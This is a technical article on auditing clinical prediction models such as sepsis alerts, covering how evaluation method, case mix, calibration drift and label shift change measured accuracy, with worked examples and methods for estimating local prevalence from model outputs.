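Whether researchers evaluate a model per patient or per score can change its measured accuracy more than moving it to another hospital does. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's second model on 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of them with sepsis. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%. When they counted every score separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%. An auditor who compares two sites without checking that both were evaluated the same way may mistake this difference for a change in the patients.

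Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one locally trained model on the same 198,494 encounters under three definitions that computers can work out from health records. Performance varied substantially and was best under Sepsis-3, which is based on organ failure. Case mix can't explain any of that variation, because the encounters were identical.

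Case mix can differ widely even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services at a single institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of recorded variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect how many patients each service had, since smaller groups produce fewer significant results. Lactate, a blood marker, was the only variable linked to sepsis in all nine services. Simple scoring rules lost discrimination in services where their components were weak predictors, while the discrimination of machine-learning models was steadier.

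Published studies of sepsis models cover an even wider range of patients. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reviews 34 studies, 31 of them retrospective, in which the reported prevalence ranged from 0.15% to 50%. An average AUROC across such varied studies would be of little use to a particular hospital.

### Changes after deployment

A model can also lose accuracy at the hospital where it was validated. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

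The table gives the AUROC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC after six months of use | Slope at validation | Slope after six months of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
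| D | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration of systems A and B worsened before their discrimination did. During the first six months, their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86, while their AUROC fell by only 0.01.

Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened mainly as more inputs were missing or arrived late. In the pooled analyses, missing and late inputs explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for changes in the patients. Prevalence can hardly explain the worsening, since its reported range within each system was 0.6 percentage points or less.

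This is some evidence that case mix isn't always the main reason accuracy changes, but it comes from four anonymous systems in one organisation, and the associations don't establish causes. The measures of the patient population were fairly coarse, mostly demographics, prevalence and other available data from the records, so they might have missed a shift towards milder or more complicated illness. The systems could also have changed the outcomes they were predicting. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the high prediction looks like a mistake.

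### Predicting the drop from published details

*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) examines whether a model's published details predict how much accuracy it will lose, using 100 studies of AI for eye photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans. The median drop in AUROC between internal and external tests was 0.09. Among the CT studies, the change ranged from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.21. The RARE25 entry that fell from 0.95 to 0.77 had twice the median drop.

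The researchers recorded up to 13 features of each study, such as the number of training images, the type of model and the internal AUROC, and trained a program to predict the drop from them. Its R² was −0.34 with three features and −0.61 with all 13. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average drop.

That result deserves little weight. The PubMed search reportedly found exactly 100 records and the researchers excluded none of them, which is hard to believe for such a broad topic. One table marks six of the 13 features as not extracted, although the analysis relied on them. A flexible model fitted to 100 studies also tends to fit noise, so a negative R² may reflect the method more than the features.

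The 13 features did not include disease prevalence or severity among the external patients either, so the audit can't show whether case mix predicts the drop. This would be hard to find out from publications anyway, because only 35 of the 100 studies reported the demographics of their training patients.

### Language models and the missing healthy patients

Developers often test language models on medical exam questions or published case reports. As samples of patients, these are more selective than the case-control studies that overstate the accuracy of ordinary tests, because case-control studies at least include healthy people. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and the answer to an exam question about diagnosis is nearly always a disease. Synthetic Hospital has a similar bias because its cases come from medical-education material.

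If every patient in a test is ill, specificity can't be calculated, because there are no patients without the disease for the model to wrongly flag. Suppose a language model recognises the disease in 90% of these cases and is then used in a clinic where 2% of patients have it. The test result is equally compatible with a specificity of 99% in the clinic, where about 65% of the model's alerts would be right, and a specificity of 50%, where 3.5% would be.

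The 90% may not carry over either, and could be too low or too high. Published hard cases are harder than most patients' cases, which would make the model look worse than it is. Exam questions could make it look better, because their writers usually pick out the relevant symptoms and include a decisive clue, whereas a patient at the clinic may mention the important symptom last or not at all. To measure the false-alarm rate, a developer would have to include ordinary patients, most of whom have a minor illness or nothing wrong.

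## How can an auditor tell a different case mix from a model that does not fit?

Once some local patients have confirmed diagnoses, an auditor may find that the model is less accurate than the developer reported. The local patients may be more alike than the development patients, so that even correct risk estimates rank them poorly, or the estimates may be wrong for the local patients. Retraining can fix wrong estimates, but it can't do much if the model's inputs barely distinguish the patients.

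A second hypothetical model sorts patients into three risk groups. Its developer reports an AUROC of 0.82, but the AUROC among 1,000 local patients is 0.74.

| Risk group | Predicted risk | Development patients | With disease | Local patients | With disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 500 | 20 | 400 | 24 |
| Medium | 20% | 320 | 64 | 450 | 90 |
| High | 60% | 180 | 108 | 150 | 78 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 192 | 1,000 | 192 |

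Prevalence is the same in both places, so it can't explain the 0.08 drop. But more of the local patients are in the medium-risk group, and the predicted risks no longer fit the low-risk and high-risk groups, where 6% of patients have the disease instead of 4%, and 52% instead of 60%. The auditor needs to know how much of the drop comes from each change.

### Errors to rule out first

Performance can drop for reasons that have little to do with the patients. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data and will do worse on any new patients, including those from the developer's own hospital. Two hospitals that use the same coding system for laboratory tests may give equivalent tests different codes, leaving a blank in the model's input where a result should be.

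The developer's own performance figure may also be too high because the training data contained clues to the outcome that the model would not have in use. Suppose a developer trains a sepsis model on records up to the start of sepsis for patients who had it, and on records of the whole stay for everyone else. The model can then learn that coming off a ventilator, which tends to happen near discharge, is a sign of not having sepsis. This does not help on a ward, where the model has to predict sepsis before anyone knows how the stay will end.

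### How alike are the two groups?

Comparing the development and audit patients one feature at a time gives a long list of differences but no overall measure of how much the groups differ. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) suggests pooling the patients and fitting a "membership model", which predicts whether each patient came from the development population. Its inputs should include at least the original model's inputs and the true diagnosis. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable on those features.

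One study tried this with a model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a leg vein) that was developed on 1,295 primary care patients. The last column compares the observed odds of a clot with the odds the model predicted.

| Sample | Patients | With a clot | Membership AUROC | Clot model's AUROC | Observed odds ÷ predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 | 1 |
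| 1 (primary care) | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| 2 (primary care) | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 3 (hospital) | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.9 |

Patients in sample 1 were hard to distinguish from the development patients, so Debray and colleagues regard it as a test of whether the original result is reproducible, not of whether the model works on different patients. The model still substantially overestimated risk in that sample. In samples 2 and 3, the AUROC rose because predicted risks were more spread out than in the development sample.

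The membership AUROC is a poor guide to the size of a drop. In the invented example, a membership model given the risk group and the diagnosis would reach only 0.57, about the same as for sample 1. Calculating the membership AUROC also requires the developer's patient-level data, which a hospital may not be able to get. Debray and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor, which is the predicted risk on the log-odds scale. An auditor can calculate both for local patients and compare them with the published values. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 1.36 to 1.25, so the local patients' predicted risks are closer together.

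### The AUROC to expect if the risks are right

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg proposed a more direct benchmark in 2010. The auditor assumes that every predicted risk is correct and calculates the AUROC the model would then have among the local patients. One way is to randomly assign each patient a simulated diagnosis, with the probability of a positive diagnosis equal to the predicted risk, and calculate the AUROC. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, advise repeating this at least 100 times.

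A formula gives nearly the same answer without random numbers:

Expected AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums cover every pair of patients i and j, and p is the predicted risk. The term pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the probability that i has the disease and j does not, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if i has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, call this kind of measure the model-based concordance. It does not use the local diagnoses.

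In the invented example, if the predicted risks were correct, there would be 16 cases in the low group, 90 in the medium group and 90 in the high group, and the expected AUROC would be 0.78. The drop from 0.82 to 0.78 is therefore due to case mix, and the drop from 0.78 to 0.74 is due to misfit. Calculated from unrounded values, the share due to case mix is about 45% of the total drop.

This split assumes that the model's predicted risks were correct in the development population. If the model was overfitted, its risks are probably too extreme and the expected AUROC will be too high in every population. An auditor can check this by also calculating the model-based concordance for the development patients. A large gap between that figure and the reported AUROC suggests that the model did not fit the development population either.

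van Klaveren and colleagues also calculate a version after recalibrating the risks to the local outcomes. The invented model's local calibration slope is about 0.8, which means its risks are too spread out. With that corrected, the expected AUROC is 0.74, the same as the observed figure. Overly extreme risks therefore account for all of the misfit in this example.

### An unchanged AUROC can hide a bad fit

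Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.92. When they made the new patients more alike but left the effects of the inputs unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.88. The AUROC expected if the predicted risks were correct was also 0.88 or 0.89, so the model was performing as well as it could in these patients. In another simulation, the new patients were more varied but the input had a weaker effect. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, although correct risks would have given 0.96.

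They compared this method with a permutation test, which shuffles patients between the two populations to see whether the change in AUROC is larger than expected by chance. The test flagged a change in 18% to 39% of the samples where only the case mix had changed, and in 1% to 3% of those where the model had become wrong. An auditor who relied on it would tend to reject sound models and approve faulty ones.

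The same thing happens with real patients. Nieboer and colleagues used one trial to develop a model that predicts death within six months of a serious head injury, then tested it on 14 other studies. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the original trial. The table below shows four of the 14 results. The last column gives the AUROC after refitting the model to each study's own patients, which shows how well a model with the same inputs could perform there.

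| Study | Expected if risks are right | Observed | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| HIT I | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| EBIC | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, case mix explains nearly all of the small drop in performance, and refitting the model gains nothing. In HIT I, the model reached 0.72, slightly better than the original, but it should have reached 0.77 given how varied the patients were. In EBIC, the model did better than its predicted risks implied, probably because the inputs were stronger predictors there.

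### Reweighting the development patients

The auditor can also estimate how the model would have performed in the development population with the local case mix. To do this, the auditor weights each development patient by the local share of that kind of patient divided by the development share. In the invented example, low-risk patients get a weight of 400/500, or 0.8, medium-risk patients 1.41 and high-risk patients 0.83. The reweighted AUROC is 0.78.

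The reweighted figure matches the model-based figure here because the model's risks were exactly right in the development population. In practice the two can differ, because reweighting uses the development patients' outcomes and the model-based method uses the risks the model predicted for them. Reweighting can also adjust for features that the model doesn't use, such as age or referral route, if both sites recorded them. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose this kind of weighting to separate the effect of case mix from a failure of the model to generalise.

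The share of AUROC loss attributed to case mix can depend on how the analyst calculates it. Gulati and colleagues attributed about half of the AUROC lost by their cardiovascular models to case mix, but Van Calster and colleagues attributed about a third of the loss to it for the same models. An auditor should probably report such shares as rough fractions.

### Splitting the error instead of the AUROC

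Average error divides neatly into contributions from individual patients, unlike the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in average error into a part due to changes in the features and a part due to changes in the relation between features and outcome.

One method compares the two populations only over the kinds of patients that both contain. If p is the share of a certain kind of patient in the development population and q is the local share, its weight in this shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q). The weights are estimated by training a classifier to tell development patients from local ones, which is a membership model without the diagnosis. Patients get the most weight when the classifier can't tell which population they came from.

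For the invented model, with squared error (the squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 or 0), the steps are:

| Patient mix | Outcomes from | Average squared error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Development | 0.1136 | – |
| Shared | Development | 0.1183 | 0.0047 |
| Shared | Local | 0.1293 | 0.0110 |
| Local | Local | 0.1331 | 0.0038 |

Only the outcomes change between the middle two rows, so the rise of 0.0110 between them comes from a changed relation between features and disease. The other two rises come from the mix of patients and add up to 0.0085, or 44% of the total rise. Splitting the AUROC gave almost the same share for patient mix.

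Cai and colleagues tested the method by predicting employment from US census data, where they could create the shifts themselves. In one test the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and accuracy in the general population was 66%. Most of the loss came from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data, and training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were over-represented but other ages were included, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A hospital would similarly have to choose between collecting new cases and reweighting the developer's.

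This comparison fails where the two populations don't overlap. If a model developed on adults moves to a children's clinic, an auditor can't tell whether the risk at a given age has changed, because the development data include no children. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of change in the relation between predictors and outcome can then take any value. They propose pairing patients in one population with the most similar patients in the other and comparing their outcomes. This always produces an estimate, but for the children's clinic it would compare six-year-olds with the youngest adults, which a doctor would be unlikely to accept.

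Average performance can also hide a serious failure in a small group. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups in which performance has dropped sharply, then searches for the variables responsible. A clinical expert first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth detecting.

### When there are too few patients

The invented clinic has 192 diagnosed cases, more than many hospitals could collect, but the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC of 0.74 still runs from about 0.70 to 0.78. Misfit could therefore account for anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.08 of the drop. With 200 patients and 38 cases, the interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.82, and the auditor couldn't be sure that accuracy had fallen at all.

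van Klaveren and colleagues found much the same in simulated centres of 200 patients, where about 15% had the outcome. The AUROC measured at a single centre had a standard deviation of about 0.05. They reduced the typical error from 0.047 to 0.028 by estimating all 40 centres together, which pulls each centre's calibration towards the average. That helps a hospital group that uses one model at many sites. But it also makes an unusual site look more ordinary than it is, and an unusual site may be the one the auditor is worried about.

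The expected AUROC is much less affected by small numbers of cases, because it depends only on the predicted risks. An auditor can calculate it by running the model in silent mode on thousands of undiagnosed patients. If it is well below the AUROC the developer reported, some loss of discrimination is likely even if the model fits perfectly.

### Severity that nobody recorded

These methods can adjust only for recorded features, so a difference in case mix that those features don't capture will look like a model that doesn't fit.

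Suppose that half of the high-risk development patients had symptoms for weeks, and that 80% of this half had the disease, compared with 40% of the other half, making 60% overall. If only 30% of the local high-risk patients have had symptoms for weeks, and the risk in each subgroup is unchanged, 52% will have the disease, as in the invented example. A different hidden mix among the low-risk patients could likewise explain the 6% in that group. The "misfit" half of the drop would then be case mix too, and the remedy would be to record how long symptoms had lasted.

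Cai and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by leaving education out of the West Virginia data they used to train an employment model. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Their method correctly detected that the relation between features and outcome had changed, but could not identify why. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

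In Debray and colleagues' hospital sample, the odds of a clot were almost twice what the model predicted. The prevalence was nearly the same as in the development sample, yet fewer patients had a swollen calf or an abnormal blood test. They think the model lacked important predictors. Family doctors may have referred patients partly because of signs that the model does not use.

An auditor may also blame case mix when the cause is missing data. If a hospital often fails to record an input and the software fills in the average, the predicted risks will bunch together and the expected AUROC will fall, even though the patients are just as varied as before.

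### The disease and the way a hospital records it

That mistake happens because hospital data depend on both the disease, which has causes and effects in the body, and the way the hospital observes its patients, including which tests staff order, when they order them, which machines they use and what they write down. For example, a heart attack is the death of heart muscle, which nobody on the ward sees directly. The record contains blood results and tracings that someone decided to obtain, and that decision is often informative too.

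A model trained on such records learns both processes because both help it predict, as with the donepezil prescriptions in the dementia model. Deleting every input that depends on local practice is a doubtful remedy, since nearly everything in the record partly reflects how the hospital works. No experiments seem to have measured how much of the typical loss in performance comes from differences in practice and how much from avoidable errors such as overfitting.

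One possible solution is to build two models. A process model, trained separately for each site, estimates the patient's underlying condition from the local data. A disease model, shared by all sites, predicts the diagnosis from that condition. De Fauw and colleagues used this design for three-dimensional scans of the retina. Their system was wrong about whether a patient needed a specialist in 5.5% of cases on the original type of scanner and in 46% on another type. They then retrained only the process model, which maps the layers of tissue, and the error rate on the new scanner fell to about 3%.

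This result is strong evidence that the scanner caused the errors, because retraining the tissue map would probably not have removed them if different patients had been the cause. But De Fauw and colleagues knew which tissue layers mattered and could label them by hand. The same test is much harder to run on ordinary health records, because nobody has a complete list of the underlying conditions.

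### Identifying the type of shift in images

For imaging models, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* describes a method that needs no local diagnoses. It compares a reference set of images, similar to those used for validation, with a batch of new ones:

1. One test compares the model's outputs on the two sets. Another compares general features of the images, which a separate network extracts without having been trained on any diagnosis.
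2. If either test finds a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the reference set to match it.
3. If the image features no longer differ, the method reports a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, it reports a covariate shift. It reports a mixed shift if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The tests simulated shifts by changing the proportions of diseased patients, of women, or of images from each scanner or source, and each test was repeated 200 times. The method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of changes in scanner or source with 500 images (250 examinations for mammograms). With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of mixed shifts, but only about 75% to 77% on one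 of the chest X-ray collections. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, and slightly more often on mammograms.

In these experiments, tests of the model's outputs alone detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women on chest X-rays, and with 250 mammogram examinations they detected only 25% of scanner changes. A steady alert rate in silent mode is therefore weak evidence that the images are the same as before.

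The method can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change of patients, because it counts both as covariate shift. A clinic with milder cases could easily get the same result as a clinic with a new scanner. Its developers suggest adding details such as age and sex, which would help with recorded differences. None of their experiments varied disease severity alone.

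## Can local prevalence be estimated from the model's own outputs?

One step of that method, estimating the new prevalence from the model's outputs, is useful on its own. The new clinic may not know that 2% of its patients have the disease, but it can measure the alert rate by running the model in silent mode. If sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the development population, as label shift implies, the clinic can calculate the prevalence from the alert rate.

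### From alert rate to prevalence

The alert rate is the denominator of the PPV formula, true alerts plus false ones:

alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The auditor measures the alert rate and takes sensitivity and specificity from the developer's report, which leaves prevalence as the only unknown. Solving for it gives:

prevalence = (alert rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

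At the clinic, the estimated prevalence is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8, or 2%. The model's positive rate there is 11.6%, and only the 1.6 percentage points above its 10% false-positive rate depend on the prevalence.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. Here that estimate would be 11.6%, almost six times the true figure. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula "adjusted classify and count" or the confusion-matrix method (a confusion matrix is a table of predictions against true diagnoses). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed a general version in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists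 had published a forerunner in 1966.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator fails if sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, because its denominator is then zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a test flags diseased and non-diseased people equally often, so its alert rate is the same at any prevalence.

### How precise is the estimate?

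If sensitivity and specificity are known exactly and the clinic runs the model on n patients, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = alert rate × (1 − alert rate) / (n × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²)

With 5,000 patients, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 0.9% to 3.1%. The clinic would get the same precision by establishing the true diagnosis in a random sample of about 600, so one patient whose true diagnosis is known gives roughly as much information as eight who have only a model output.

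In practice the developer has only estimated sensitivity and specificity, from m diseased and r non-diseased patients. Rogan and Gladen's longer formula allows for this:

variance = [alert rate × (1 − alert rate) / n + sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence² / m + specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)² / r] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The hypothetical model's developer tested 200 diseased and 800 non-diseased patients. With those sample sizes, the interval for the clinic's prevalence runs from −0.8% to 4.8%, and nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Running the model on a million local patients would narrow the interval only to about −0.5% to 4.5%. For a better estimate, an auditor should ask the developer for a larger test of specificity before collecting more local scores.

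Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In an earlier validation study, the test's sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity was 96.9%. Correcting for these lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

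Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the formula often gives negative prevalences and ignores uncertainty in the test's accuracy. The longer variance formula accounts for that uncertainty, but the interval Rogan and Gladen built from it relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

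A negative estimate can show that the developer's specificity does not apply at the clinic. If the clinic's alert rate were 7%, the formula would give a prevalence of about −4%. As long as the model flags diseased patients more often than others, its false-positive rate can't be higher than its alert rate. So, sampling error aside, its specificity at this clinic would have to be at least 93%, above the developer's 90%.

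### Models with several diagnoses

Some models choose among several diagnoses, such as pneumonia, heart failure or neither. Lipton and colleagues' method, black box shift estimation, handles any number of classes and needs only the model's predictions. It uses three quantities:

- C is a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of development patients whom the model put in class i and who truly belonged to class j.
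- μ lists the share of local patients whom the model puts in each class.
- w lists, for each class, the local prevalence divided by the development prevalence.

Under label shift these are related by a matrix equation:

μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ

For the invented model, this amounts to two equations:

0.116 = 0.18 × w(disease) + 0.08 × w(no disease)

0.884 = 0.02 × w(disease) + 0.72 × w(no disease)

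The solution is 0.1 and 1.225. Multiplying these by the development prevalences of 20% and 80% gives 2% and 98%, as before.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true prevalence as the samples grow, under three conditions. Label shift must hold, every class found in the target population must also occur in the development population, and C must be invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of predictions is a mixture of the others'. The model need not be accurate or calibrated, but a more accurate one gives a tighter estimate, because the error depends on how close C is to being non-invertible, much as the two-class error depends on sensitivity + specificity − 1.

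The error also grows with the difference between the two populations. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise developers who can choose their cases but know nothing about the target population to include equal numbers from each class. The enriched test sets that make a reported PPV misleading are therefore useful for estimating prevalence.

An auditor can also use the model's outputs to test whether prevalence has changed. Under the same three conditions, the prevalences are unchanged if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions is unchanged, so the auditor can compare outputs from the development and local populations with a standard statistical test. If the label shift assumption fails, the outputs can change for other reasons, or stay the same even though the patients have changed.

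Lipton and colleagues motivated their method with medical diagnosis but tested it on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They created the shifts by resampling the images, so label shift was guaranteed.

### Estimating prevalence from the scores

The methods above treat a patient who barely crosses the threshold the same as one with a very high score. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published an alternative in 2002 that uses the scores themselves and finds the prevalence under which the local scores are most likely. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, write it out as an iterative algorithm. For a yes-or-no diagnosis it goes as follows:

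1. Take the development prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Recalculate every local patient's risk for the current estimate, by multiplying the odds from the model's score by (odds of the estimated prevalence / odds of the development prevalence).
3. Average the new risks. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the invented model gives only two scores, 69% to patients it flags and 2.7% to the rest, which are the true risks in the development population. At the clinic it flags 11.6% of patients, so the average score is 10.4%. But the scores still assume the development prevalence of 20%. Recalculating them for a prevalence of 10.4% lowers the average to 7.1%. Repeating this step with each new average gives 5.5%, then 4.5%, and the estimate settles at 2.0% after about 30 rounds.

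This matches the simple formula's answer, because a model with only two scores provides no information beyond its alerts. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with very coarse scores. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, maximum likelihood with finer scores had between a half and a tenth of the confusion-matrix method's squared error.

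### Why the scores must be calibrated

The advantage disappears if the scores are wrong. Suppose the invented model flags the same patients but is overconfident, giving those it flags an 80% probability of disease and the rest 1%. The algorithm then converges to a prevalence of 6.2%, about three times the true value. The simple formula would still give 2%, because it uses the measured sensitivity and specificity, not the scores.

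Garg and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true local prevalence if the model is calibrated in the development population and its confusion matrix is invertible. They also give an example in which the model is miscalibrated and the estimate's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated until someone corrects them. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar showed in 2020 that maximum likelihood does worse than the confusion-matrix method with a network's raw scores but better after a suitable correction. Theirs was bias-corrected temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number and adds a fitted constant for each class. Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show the same reversal. The table gives the squared error in the estimated prevalence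 ratios, multiplied by 1,000, for large shifts and 1,000 labelled images from the original population:

| Method | Raw scores | After bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions, uncorrected | 53.2 | – |
| Confusion matrix, regularised | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 17.7 | 3.8 |

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2021) reached a similar conclusion. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) reports that they found the maximum-likelihood algorithm dependable only when there were few classes and the model was calibrated, and that otherwise it often failed to converge. A model for a single disease has few classes, so the main concern is whether it is calibrated.

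Fitting the correction requires data on labelled patients from the development population, and hospitals seldom have these data. If the developer supplies only sensitivity and specificity, the simple formula is the safer choice. If the developer can also show that the model is well calibrated in the developer's own patients, maximum likelihood should give a more precise prevalence estimate from the same number of local scores.

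### Regularised and Bayesian versions

When there are few labelled patients or some classes are rare, inverting the confusion matrix can turn small errors into large ones. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' regularised method, in the table above, adds a penalty that pulls every prevalence ratio towards 1, which means no change from the development population. This makes the estimate steadier, but for the invented model it would pull the estimate towards 20%, which is ten times too high.

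In *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) give the confusion matrix and the local prevalences a joint prior distribution, then update it with the developer's counts and the local predictions instead of inverting the matrix. This produces a posterior distribution for each prevalence that excludes negative values and stays wide when the model can't tell two classes apart. An auditor can also include outside knowledge in the prior, such as a regional survey of the disease.

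For the clinic, with 5,000 local patients and the developer's 1,000, a prior that treats every prevalence as equally likely gives an interval of roughly 0.2% to 4.8%. The interval no longer includes impossible negative values, but its upper end is unchanged because the data contain no more information about specificity.

*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) adds a similarity graph so that similar classes share information. Its total error across the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, was 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the best rival method. The advantage was smaller with ten classes, and a yes-or-no model has no related classes that could share information. Zhang and colleagues' method first counts the model's most confident predictions, then works through the rest in order of confidence, updating the prevalence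 estimate as it goes.

Kimura tested only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Zhang and colleagues only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both used non-medical images with artificial shifts. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) is closer to clinical use because it includes tests on antibody data.

Other researchers estimate prevalence continuously, as in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025). Lipton and colleagues note that looking further back includes more patients, which reduces random error but makes the estimate less up to date. A small clinic might need a year to see 5,000 patients, by which time a seasonal disease would have come and gone.

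### What if specificity is different at the clinic?

All of these estimators assume label shift, which is a strong assumption given the evidence that specificity varies between hospitals. In every row of the table below, the true prevalence is 2% and the auditor uses the developer's sensitivity and specificity, both 90%, in the formula.

| True local sensitivity | True local specificity | Alert rate | Estimated prevalence |
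|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 88% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 92% | 9.6% | −0.5% |

Because so few patients have the disease, a ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes the prevalence estimate, but a two-point error in specificity more than doubles it or makes it negative. Specificity can easily differ that much between hospitals, as it did among the four health systems that used Epic's second sepsis model, although the thresholds were chosen separately for each system.

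The error also makes the model look better than it is. If the auditor puts the estimated prevalence of 4.5% into Bayes' rule with the developer's sensitivity and specificity, the forecast PPV is 30%, but the true PPV is 13%. The extra false alarms raise the estimated prevalence, which in turn raises the forecast PPV.

The auditor can reduce this risk by estimating prevalence at a higher threshold than the one staff will use. Suppose the invented model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% at the higher threshold. If false alarms are a fifth more common at the clinic than in the development population, the estimate is 4.5% at the usual threshold and 2.3% at the higher one. Random error is also smaller at the higher threshold.

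Comparing thresholds also tests the label shift assumption. Under label shift, every threshold should give the same prevalence apart from random error, so a gap between 4.5% and 2.3% suggests that something besides prevalence has changed. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general test, in which the auditor reweights the development patients to the estimated prevalences and checks whether their inputs then resemble those of the local patients. Unlike the threshold comparison, this test needs the developer's patient-level data.

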